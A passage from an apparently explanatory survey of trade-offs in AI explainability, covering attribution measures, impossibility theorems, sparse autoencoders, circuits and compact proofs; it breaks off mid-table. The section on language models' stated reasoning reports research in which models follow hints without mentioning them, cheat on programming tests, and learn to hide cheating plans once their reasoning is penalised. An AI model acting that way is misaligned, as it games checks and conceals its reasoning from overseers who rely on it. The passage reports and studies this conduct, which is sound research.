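Most people given the medium explanations had low scores, although the researchers had expected these explanations to work best. Three of the top four scores, including the highest of 8.4, came from people given the most sound and complete explanations. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 wrong ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. Explanations that were highly sound but incomplete led to some of the worst scores.

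Completeness probably mattered more because the overview told people how the parts fitted together. Half of the participants who referred to it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The sheets about the actual trees were hard to read and drew attention away from the rest. People who had them looked at the overview about half as often as people with the single-feature version, and needed more clarification. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, so listing the information it used was not enough to rule out other guesses.

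Soundness still had benefits. Only people in the high/high group correctly described how the system chose songs, and the three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the single-feature version. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. The scoring may also have favoured sound explanations, because the researchers counted it as a mistake to say that the system followed a single path through one tree, as the medium explanation suggested. That is a fair test of understanding, and it shows that readers who believe a simplification can misunderstand the system.

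The experiment can only suggest whether soundness or completeness matters more, because each group had just four or five people and no group had low levels of both. Kulesza and colleagues recommend making explanations both sound and complete, and reducing soundness first if people find them too much effort. Reducing soundness suits a song recommender better than a bank, where a false reason could lead someone to pay off the wrong debt.

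Changing how detail is presented may avoid some of this trade-off. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports a study in which people who could open the details step by step took in significantly more content than people who got summaries, with a similar mental load. Showing all the details at once did not consistently help people criticise the training data. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, but the summaries did not necessarily tell them enough.

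### Faithful or merely convincing

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg warned natural language processing researchers not to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. People can judge whether an explanation seems convincing, but they usually cannot see what the model computed, so their approval is not evidence of faithfulness.

Choosing an explanation method by reviewers' approval can hide faulty models. Suppose a company tests two heatmap methods on 100 animal classifiers, ten of which rely on the background. One method always highlights what the classifier used, while the other highlights the animal in every picture. If reviewers approve whenever they see the animal highlighted, the faithful method gets 90% approval and the useless one gets 100%. The company would pick the useless method and get no warning about the ten faulty classifiers.

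Real heatmaps can have a similar problem. Rudin shows two that look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog, although one gives the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". Researchers who publish only the heatmap for the correct label can make an uninformative method look good.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested what happens when developers train a model to have plausible explanations. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. In some datasets they added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They tried several kinds of *explanation-guided learning*, which uses a person's marking of the relevant evidence during training, in this case the outline of the item.

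Two of the training methods penalised the network when its heatmap fell outside the item, which raised the share of the heatmap on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers broke the link between the shortcut and the answer, these methods improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Another method, which did not use the heatmap, trained the network on extra images in which everything except the item was blank. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the item.

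Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful, as measured by changing the parts of the image that each explanation ranked highly. In one setting with the coloured square, a combination of methods made the network more accurate and less dependent on the square, and made its heatmaps more plausible, but the faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps had shifted towards the item more than the network's behaviour had. Before this training, a heatmap could be faithful because it pointed to the square. The images were artificial, so the effects may differ in size on medical scans, but the researchers needed artificial images to know exactly what the shortcut was.

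### Language models' stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read and often convincing, so researchers have tested whether it includes what changed the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, either by giving them example questions in which the correct option was always "A" or by suggesting an answer in the prompt. Suggested answers lowered accuracy the most, by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never included either influence, and instead contained ordinary-sounding arguments for the wrong answer.

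Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% (both models are now out of date). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

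The same researchers also trained a model on tasks where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A person who read only the model's reasoning would have had little chance of noticing that it used the hint.

Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when using a hint took several steps, because the models generally needed to write those steps out. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to why it favoured one of four options.

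Rewarding reasoning that looks good could remove even this advantage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model's written reasoning often described its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to leave them out and often went on cheating.

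## Conflicts among measures of feature attributions

A feature attribution, like a language model's written reasoning, can score well without being faithful. Researchers seldom know how much each feature matters to a large network, so they use formulas as proxies for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. These formulas often favour different attributions. Some of the conflicts are provable and would remain no matter how good the methods became, while others come from a poor method or a poor formula.

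### Turning criteria into numbers

Most measures of faithfulness delete some features and check whether the output changes by as much as the attribution implies. If φᵢ is the attribution to feature i of an input x, and S is the set of deleted features, the measures compare two numbers:

predicted effect = sum of φᵢ over the features in S

actual effect = f(x) − f(x without S)

*Faithfulness correlation*, one of the standard measures described in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), is the correlation between these numbers over many sets S. *Infidelity* is the average of their squared difference, so lower is better. The invented bank's refused applicant had attributions of −24 for income, −12 for debt and −4 for years in the job. Replacing their debt with the average raises the score from 50 to 62, so the actual effect of the debt is −12,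 as predicted. Because the model is linear, the attributions also predict the effect of every other set exactly, so the correlation is 1 and the infidelity is 0.

Multiplying all three attributions by ten would leave the correlation at 1, but the applicant would be told that debt had lowered their score by 120 points. Infidelity would detect this error. *Deletion* and *insertion* scores, which track the output as features are removed or restored in order of importance, would also miss it, because they use only the ranking. *EvalAttAI* (2023) also questions whether these two scores measure faithfulness reliably.

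All these measures depend on what "deleting" a feature means. If the bank replaced features with zero instead of the average, the same applicant's attributions would be +60, −30 and +20, and income would count strongly in their favour instead of against them. Both sets of numbers are correct, but each will score better on a deletion test that uses the same replacement values. Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's output for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, mainly advises reporting such choices along with the attribution.

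Robustness measures compare the explanations of similar inputs. *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Average-sensitivity uses the average change instead, so it can hide a rare but large jump. An explainer that gave every applicant the same three numbers would have a perfect score of 0 on both measures. A large change in the explanation may also be faithful. If the bank ignores years in the job for applicants under 25, the explanation ought to change on an applicant's 25th birthday.

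For simplicity, researchers count the features with a non-zero attribution or compute an entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|

The bank's attribution has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. An attribution over 40 features, with 96.1% of the total on one and 0.1% on each of the rest, has an entropy of only 0.44 bits. It is much simpler than the bank's by entropy but about 13 times as complex by number of features. Neither measure depends on whether the prominent features are the right ones.

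### A conflict with two features

Suppose a lender approves an application (output 1) if the applicant has both a job and a guarantor, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). For an approved applicant, deleting either feature alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. An attribution that gives each feature its exact removal effect must therefore assign 1 to each, for a total of 2.

Many methods also require the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, here the output for someone with neither feature. That difference is 1 − 0 = 1. The attributions cannot add up to both 1 and 2, so no method can meet both requirements for this lender.

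Shapley values keep the total at 1. They add the features one at a time, record how much each raises the output, and average over the possible orders:

| Order | Job adds | Guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor, then job | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

An applicant who wonders what would happen if they lost their job needs the removal effect. "One half" could suggest that they would keep half their chance of approval, when they would lose all of it. The halves are better for dividing credit for a single approval without double-counting.

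Infidelity can't be used to settle which attribution is more faithful, because the result depends on which sets of features the researcher deletes. If they delete one feature at a time, the removal effects have an error of 0 and the Shapley values have an error of ¼. If they delete both together, the removal effects sum to 2 but the output drops by only 1, so the removal effects have an error of 1, while the Shapley values have an error of 0. With all three sets weighted equally, the average error is ⅓ for the removal effects and ⅙ for the Shapley values. The lowest possible average is ⅑, from an attribution of ⅔ to each feature, which is neither the removal effect nor a share of the total. Faithfulness correlation is undefined here because the output drops by 1 for every deletion, and correlation requires values that vary.

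Suppose a second lender approves anyone with a job or a guarantor. The same applicant, who has both, would still be approved after losing either one, so both removal effects are 0. The Shapley values are still one half each, because whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. The applicant therefore gets the same Shapley values from both lenders, even though losing the job would lead to rejection only by the first.

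The trouble comes from giving each feature its own number. "You needed both a job and a guarantor" is short and completely faithful to the first lender's rule, without scoring each feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes a related approach and gives numbers to groups of features. It proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features.

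### No best explanation for every neighbourhood

The removal effects and the Shapley values both come from fitting a weighted sum of features to the model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods do this, including LIME, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and occlusion (which removes features one at a time). The methods differ in the *neighbourhood* of altered inputs over which they fit the sum and in how they measure error.

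Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that an explanation of the chosen form can achieve over all inputs. Every explanation of that form then has an error of at least d on some input. So however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, some other neighbourhood contains an input where its error is at least d. For the lender that requires both a job and a guarantor, d is ¼ if explanations are weighted sums with a constant term and error is the absolute difference in output. One such sum is off by ¼ on each of the four kinds of applicant, and none can keep its error below ¼ on all four.

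Some methods can still be better than others under the theorem. Once somebody has chosen a neighbourhood and an error measure, one explanation may clearly be the best. The bad input may also be one that the reader doesn't care about. If the model itself has the form of an explanation, as the first bank's formula does, d is 0 and the theorem implies no conflict.

### What an attribution reveals about the model

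Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on some baseline data. A method is *linear* if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

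Two models that use only income could both give a score of 50 to somebody on £30,000 and average 90 over all applicants. Completeness would then fix the attribution to income at 50 − 90 = −40 in both. But around £30,000 one model's score could rise with income while the other's falls, so the applicant cannot tell from −40 whether a pay rise would help.

The general theorem covers any test that uses such an attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. The test's guaranteed probability of recognising the first behaviour and its guaranteed probability of recognising the second add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

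This requires a feature that varies continuously around the input, baseline data that lie partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to contain the bent versions, as neural networks usually are. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone guarantee nothing about local behaviour. It does not show that the two properties conflict with each other, or that SHAP is useless for every trained network.

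The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

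The proposed alternative is to query the model directly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the features changes the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank could easily run that many evaluations and use them to answer the applicant's question directly, so completeness would no longer matter.

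Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify a random sample of other inputs. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. All four become informative once the reader knows the model is simple or smooth enough. Suppose the score rises by 2 points per £1,000 at the applicant's income. That slope alone guarantees nothing about the effect of a £10,000 pay rise. If the bank also states that the slope changes by at most 0.1 for each extra £1,000, the applicant can work out that the pay rise would add at least 15 points. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing this kind of information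 with the explanation.

### Stability against faithfulness

For the bank's linear formula, the gradient is the three weights, so it is the same for everybody and its max-sensitivity is 0. A complete attribution cannot be the same for everybody, because its numbers must add up to −40 for the refused applicant and to 0 for the average one. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved more generally in 2019 that no complete method can depend only on a model's weights when the model consists of linear pieces.

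Hidde Fokkema and colleagues found a conflict between keeping attributions continuous and using them to advise people how to change a decision. A lender might, for example, approve loans below £5,000 or above £15,000 and refuse those in between. Somebody who wants £6,000 should ask for less, and somebody who wants £14,000 should ask for more. If the sign of the attribution indicates which way to go, it has to switch from negative to positive somewhere between those two amounts. A continuous attribution must pass through zero on the way, which would imply that the size of the loan is irrelevant. An attribution that jumps from negative to positive avoids this, but has worse max-sensitivity.

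Stability can also mean that a ranking of features stays the same when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a four-line proof that a ranking without ties can't always be both stable in this sense and faithful to the model. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and retraining the same model with a different random seed reverses which of them matters more. A faithful ranking must then reverse them too, which makes it unstable. Only a ranking that allows ties can avoid this conflict. Caraker et al. found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

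Their remedy is to average the attributions of many retrained models and declare a tie when the average shows no clear difference. They report that fewer than 1% of comparisons flip when they average at least 25 models. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the one model that the lender uses.

### How short a faithful explanation can be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model and its explanation by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces each. The main theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. The proof is that if the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also be a program for the model, so the model would be simpler than assumed.

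This result is true but follows almost directly from the definition. It does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, and one mistake in a billion inputs would satisfy it. Nor does it imply that a network with a billion parameters needs a long explanation, since a much shorter program might compute the same outputs. Rao also shows that the worst mistake must be at least as large as the smallest possible change to any output. If the outputs are approvals and refusals, that is one wrong decision. If the output is a score that can take any value, the smallest possible change is arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound is uninformative.

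Another of Rao's results shows how quickly one kind of explanation grows as its error shrinks. If a model's output changes at a limited rate, it can be explained by dividing the inputs into a grid and giving one value per cell. Halving the error requires twice as many cells along every feature, so eight times as many in total for three features and about a trillion times as many for 40. The result shows only that such a grid is enough, and a shorter explanation may exist.

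Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. They prove that if a task is complex and a model performs well on it, an explanation of the model cannot be both short and completely faithful. Someone with a completely faithful explanation could run the model it describes and get the right output for an input by adding some bits of correction wherever the model predicts badly. The explanation and the corrections together therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that turns the input into the right output.

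The shortest program that produces an output is never much longer than the output, because a program can contain the answer. The limit is therefore about one bit for a yes-or-no loan decision, which rules out nothing. It matters more for models that generate long texts or images. Suzuki and Wang conclude that most explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

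### The cost of finding the best short explanation

Even when a good short explanation exists, finding the best one may be impractical. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of an approved loan applicant described by yes-or-no facts. Guaranteeing the approval might take six facts, including citizenship and the age of the applicant's account. But two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, might lead to approval for 98% of the people who share them. The other 2% is the two-fact explanation's *relevance error*. The task is to find the explanation with the lowest relevance error that uses at most k facts.

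With 100 facts and k = 5, there are about 75 million sets of five. The exact error of each depends on the model's decisions for about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations of the other 95 facts. Sampling can estimate these errors well, but it can't rule out that another set is slightly better.

Koriche and colleagues study explanations that also give each chosen fact a weight. An 8% interest rate, for example, might consist of 11 points for a short credit history minus 3 for a low debt ratio. They prove that finding the best such explanation of a neural network is *NP^PP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that combines a search with a count. Their proof turns a type of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of a formula's first few variables makes the formula true for most settings of the rest, and the network has a good enough short explanation exactly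 when the answer is yes. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. A network trained on loan data may be much easier to explain than one built from a puzzle.

In practice they minimise the *fidelity error*, the squared difference between the explanation's prediction and the model's output, averaged over similar inputs. This is much easier to estimate. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the fidelity error, where a higher σ keeps the inputs closer to the one being explained. For k = 5, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A low fidelity error thus guarantees a fairly low relevance error, but the search may miss a highly relevant explanation that predicts badly elsewhere.

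An exact solver found provably optimal solutions to a sampled version of this easier problem within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest. A faster approximate method usually had a relevance error within a few hundredths of the exact solver's. The hardness result therefore seems to limit what users can be guaranteed more than it limits the quality of the explanations they get.

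### Conflicts that a better method or measure removes

The proof about the job and the guarantor applies to every possible way of giving numbers to the two features, while an experiment can show a conflict only for the methods it tests. With Shapley values, for instance, simplicity seems to conflict with completeness, because keeping only the bank's two largest attributions leaves a total of −36 instead of −40. But Koriche and colleagues' method chooses new weights for the facts it keeps, so its short explanations add up to the model's output.

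White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, measured how fidelity changes with the number of features in a surrogate. Fidelity was the surrogate's AUC against the original model's predictions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original models give each item several labels, such as several moods for one piece of music. The experiment compared White's linear surrogate, FLEX, with decision trees and Lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero.

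| Dataset | Shallow trees | Deeper trees | FLEX with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.858 (about 3 features) | 0.764 (about 20) | 0.969 |
| Yeast | 0.828 (about 6 features) | 0.741 (about 50) | 0.964 |
| Scored on | new data | new data | the data used to fit it |

On the Emotions data, simplicity and fidelity do not conflict between 3 and 20 features. The shallow trees are both simpler and more faithful, because the deeper ones overfit their training data. A researcher who compared only deep trees of different sizes might wrongly conclude that shorter explanations are always more faithful.

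FLEX's fidelity rose steadily with the number of features on all five datasets, and on four of them it matched or beat the alternatives from about 20 features onwards. On the fifth, a tree with a single feature already reached a fidelity of 0.993. White states that FLEX was scored on the same data used to fit it, while the trees and Lasso were scored on new data. Extra features tend to improve a surrogate's fit to the data used to fit it, so the curves cannot show that FLEX is more faithful than the trees, or that its extra features would improve fidelity on new data enough to be worth reading about.

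LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than Koriche and colleagues' explanations, but only because it did not have to reproduce the model's output for the input it was explaining. Its relevance error was consistently higher.

Changing the measure can reverse a result. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes a way to make heatmaps less sensitive to noise. For two heatmap methods, this slightly worsened the usual insertion and deletion scores, which would suggest that the heatmaps became less faithful. But faithfulness rose significantly on versions of those scores designed to be robust. Both results are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the same paper introduced the stabilising method and the robust scores, and there are doubts about the usual scores.

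## Trade-offs in explaining a network's internal mechanisms

A feature attribution relates a model's output to its inputs, while a mechanistic explanation traces the output through the parts of the network. Even if a mechanistic explanation passes every test that involves switching parts off, it may still be too long for anyone to read.

### Validity and virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the four conditions that every mechanistic explanation must meet from the virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the system around it, such as the procedure that picks words from its output. It must also refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. An attribution such as "income: −24" does not qualify even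 when the number is right, because it contains no steps between input and output.

They take their virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science, and consider three of them the most important. One is simplicity, which they would rather measure by description length than by counting parts. Another is *fruitfulness*, or success in predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. The third is being *hard to vary*, which means that no small change to the explanation would raise this quantity:

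log(accuracy) − complexity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then scored four methods. Clustering groups inputs or internal activity and uses a typical member of each group to predict how the model treats the rest. Its predictions are testable, but it describes no causal steps, so it is not a valid mechanistic explanation. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy but leave room for ad hoc changes, because some of their features barely affect the model's output. Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually study them one task at a time and seldom look for general laws or for parts that several tasks share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi found compact proofs especially promising. These proofs turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance. The comparison is a little uneven, since compact proofs only evaluate explanations that other methods have found. Both authors had also worked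 on methods they scored, Ayonrinde on a variant of sparse autoencoders and Jaburi on compact proofs.

They define a virtue as a reliable sign that an explanation is true, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. The *straightforward explanation* of an output is a record of every calculation the network made to produce it. It meets all four validity conditions and is certainly true, since it proves that the network gives that output. Yet by their own assessment it lacks all three of the most important virtues: it is extremely long, it predicts nothing new, and small changes to single weights typically make no difference. A reliable sign can sometimes fail, so the example does not refute their definition. But anyone who prefers a shorter account must have a reason other than truth, most obviously that they can use it.

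Fruitfulness is also partly about usefulness, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as fruitful when it helps with a practical task, such as building a classifier or removing knowledge from a model. Success at removing knowledge is some evidence that the researchers found the right part of the network, but a feature could help a classifier merely by correlating with the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals, which suggests that the virtues don't measure only truth. Simplicity can still be a sign of truth when an explanation has to predict outputs for untested inputs.

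### Sparse autoencoders

For each *token* (a word or part of a word), a layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, produces a list of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites this list as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give the quantity that training minimises:

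loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(z)

Here x is the real activity, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and S(z) is a penalty on the active features z. The simplest penalty counts the active features, but many SAEs add up their strengths instead. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the reconstruction error. If S counts features, one more active feature that cuts the error by 0.5 lowers the total when λ is 0.3 but raises it when λ is 0.7.

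When the sparsity penalty λ is near zero, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces the network's activity almost exactly but may need hundreds of features for one token, which is hardly easier to read than the original numbers. A high λ reduces this to a handful of features, but the reconstruction then omits information that the network uses.

A larger dictionary can reduce both a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error and the number of features active on each token without explaining the network any better. In the extreme case, the dictionary would contain one entry for every possible text. Each token would then need only one active feature and the error would be zero, so no SAE could have a lower loss. But the dictionary would explain nothing, because it would only list everything the network can do.

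Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore replace the number of active features with description length. If L features out of D are active, and the strength of each takes B bits to write down, the description length is at most about:

L × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature, and it grows with the size of the dictionary. The table shows the formula's results for GPT-2 small, with B = 7. The raw activity needs no dictionary, so its length is 768 × 7 bits.

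| | Active features | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last row is the sparsest, but the published SAE has the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Adding them keeps the published SAE ahead, but by much less. The published SAE also has an advantage because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activity, while the other two methods capture all of it. On the other hand, these figures leave out the bits needed to write down the dictionary, which in the last row would have far more entries than the universe has atoms.

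Description length can also change which of two ordinary SAEs counts as better. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French and 10% are about food. One SAE has a feature for each. The other has three features that never overlap: French but not food, food but not French, and both. The two SAEs reconstruct the activity equally well.

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active, if 1% of tokens are both | 0.20 | 0.19 |
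| Bits, if 1% are both | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average number active, if 9% are both | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Bits, if 9% are both | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The three-feature SAE always has fewer active features, so a sparsity penalty encourages SAEs to split concepts into ever narrower ones. In this example, splitting reduces the description length only when French and food occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens.

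Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The smallest SAEs learned dot-like fragments, and the largest learned nearly whole digits, much like the training images. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. A person might well choose the same units, but one set of simple images cannot show that the shortest description is generally the most readable.

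Mencattini and colleagues add a third criterion, that each feature should stand for a single concept. They prove that a stricter limit on mixed features can never reduce the number of active features needed for a given error. This follows from the definitions, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the number may not increase at all. Their more informative result, which relies on a simplified model of how concepts combine, is that the increase depends on how often concepts occur together. If French and food always occurred together, one joint feature could reproduce both without error. Separate features would need two active at once, or one active and an error of 1. The joint feature would also give a shorter description, so minimising description length does not guarantee single-concept features either.

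Mencattini and colleagues then tested nine common measures of SAE quality on SAEs for Gemma, a language model from Google. They argue that a good measure of single-concept features should improve when an SAE uses more active features and makes larger errors. A measure based on a language model's judgement of the features moved in the wrong direction in 89% of comparisons on one set of SAEs. The best measure did so in 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the theorem concerns the purest SAE possible within given limits, and nobody had trained these SAEs for purity. Some of the results counted as wrong may therefore describe the SAEs correctly.

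### Circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper identifies a circuit of 26 *attention heads*, components that move information between tokens. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

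To run the circuit alone, the researchers fixed every other head at its average output on similar sentences with different names. They measured performance, F, by how far the model scored "Mary" above "John". They then applied three criteria to the circuit C and the whole model M:

- *Faithfulness*: C performs about as well as M, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: C and M still perform alike after researchers switch off any set K of the circuit's parts in both.
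- *Minimality*: for every part of C, there is some set K such that switching off that part as well as K makes a large difference to F(C).

The invented bank's small network shows how these criteria can conflict. One of its units, the debt unit, subtracts 30 points from the refused applicant's score because of their debt. Suppose the network also has a backup unit that does nothing while the debt unit works, but subtracts the same 30 points if the debt unit fails. Let F be the number of points the debt takes off the score.

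| Switched off | Whole network | Circuit with the debt unit only | Circuit with both units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Debt unit | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The debt unit alone is the smallest faithful circuit, but it is incomplete. An engineer who relied on it might switch off the debt unit to stop the bank from counting debts, but every score would stay the same. Adding the backup, which normally does nothing, makes the circuit complete but doubles its size. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the larger circuit is still minimal, because the backup matters once the debt unit is off. Someone who only wants the smallest faithful circuit would leave the backup out.

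Even their definition of minimality can conflict with faithfulness when many parts each have a small effect. Suppose 200 units each lower F by 0.15 points, and a part must change F by at least 0.3 points to pass the minimality test. None of the 200 would pass, but a circuit without them would explain nothing.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Their full circuit includes eight of these backups and achieves 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the heads that work against the right answer, came within about 3% of the model's performance, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete. The full circuit was also incomplete. A search for sets of heads whose removal makes the circuit and the model perform differently found one that left a gap as large as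 87% of the model's original performance.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria to a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin between answers, while a random set of about that size did little better than no heads. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, because many of the heads left out had been suppressing the answer. By Wang and colleagues' measure, a circuit that outperforms the model is unfaithful, just like one that falls short. The larger circuit also has too many heads to count as minimal.

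A circuit can be "minimal" in several senses, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows with a toy model of six parts. The model outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. The first part alone gives the right answer, and the others cancel out. In the circuit made of the first three parts, removing any single part causes errors, so an algorithm that removes one part at a time would stop there. But the second and third parts can be removed together, because the first is enough by itself.

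Hadad and colleagues also developed a way to find circuits that provably stay close to the model under every small change to an input. They compared it with the usual approach of testing sample inputs, on small networks for four image datasets. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed close enough over the whole range of changes. All the proven circuits did, and they were only 2% to 26% larger on average. But finding each one took between 3 and 50 minutes, while sampling took less than half a second. Current verification tools also cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

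### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Such a proof covers the model's behaviour as a whole, unlike a guarantee that holds only for small changes to particular inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

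The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) and counts the correct answers, so it needs no explanation of how the model works. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, even for this tiny model.

With an explanation, the proof can skip most of these cases:

1. The researchers examined the networks and found that they pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copy what they attend to.
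2. They wrote a program that uses this explanation to calculate a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights.
3. They proved that the program's result can never exceed the true accuracy, whichever network of this type it runs on. A poor explanation therefore leads to a low bound and never to a false one.
4. They ran the program on the trained networks and used the number of operations as a measure of the proof's length.

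The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the right answer 5 points ahead, and two unexplained parts can each shift this lead by up to 3 points. The two shifts might always cancel out, but a short proof that treats them separately must allow for a loss of 6 points, so it counts the answer as wrong. A longer proof could check how the two parts combine and so count the answer as right. This is why a tighter bound usually needs a longer proof.

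| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
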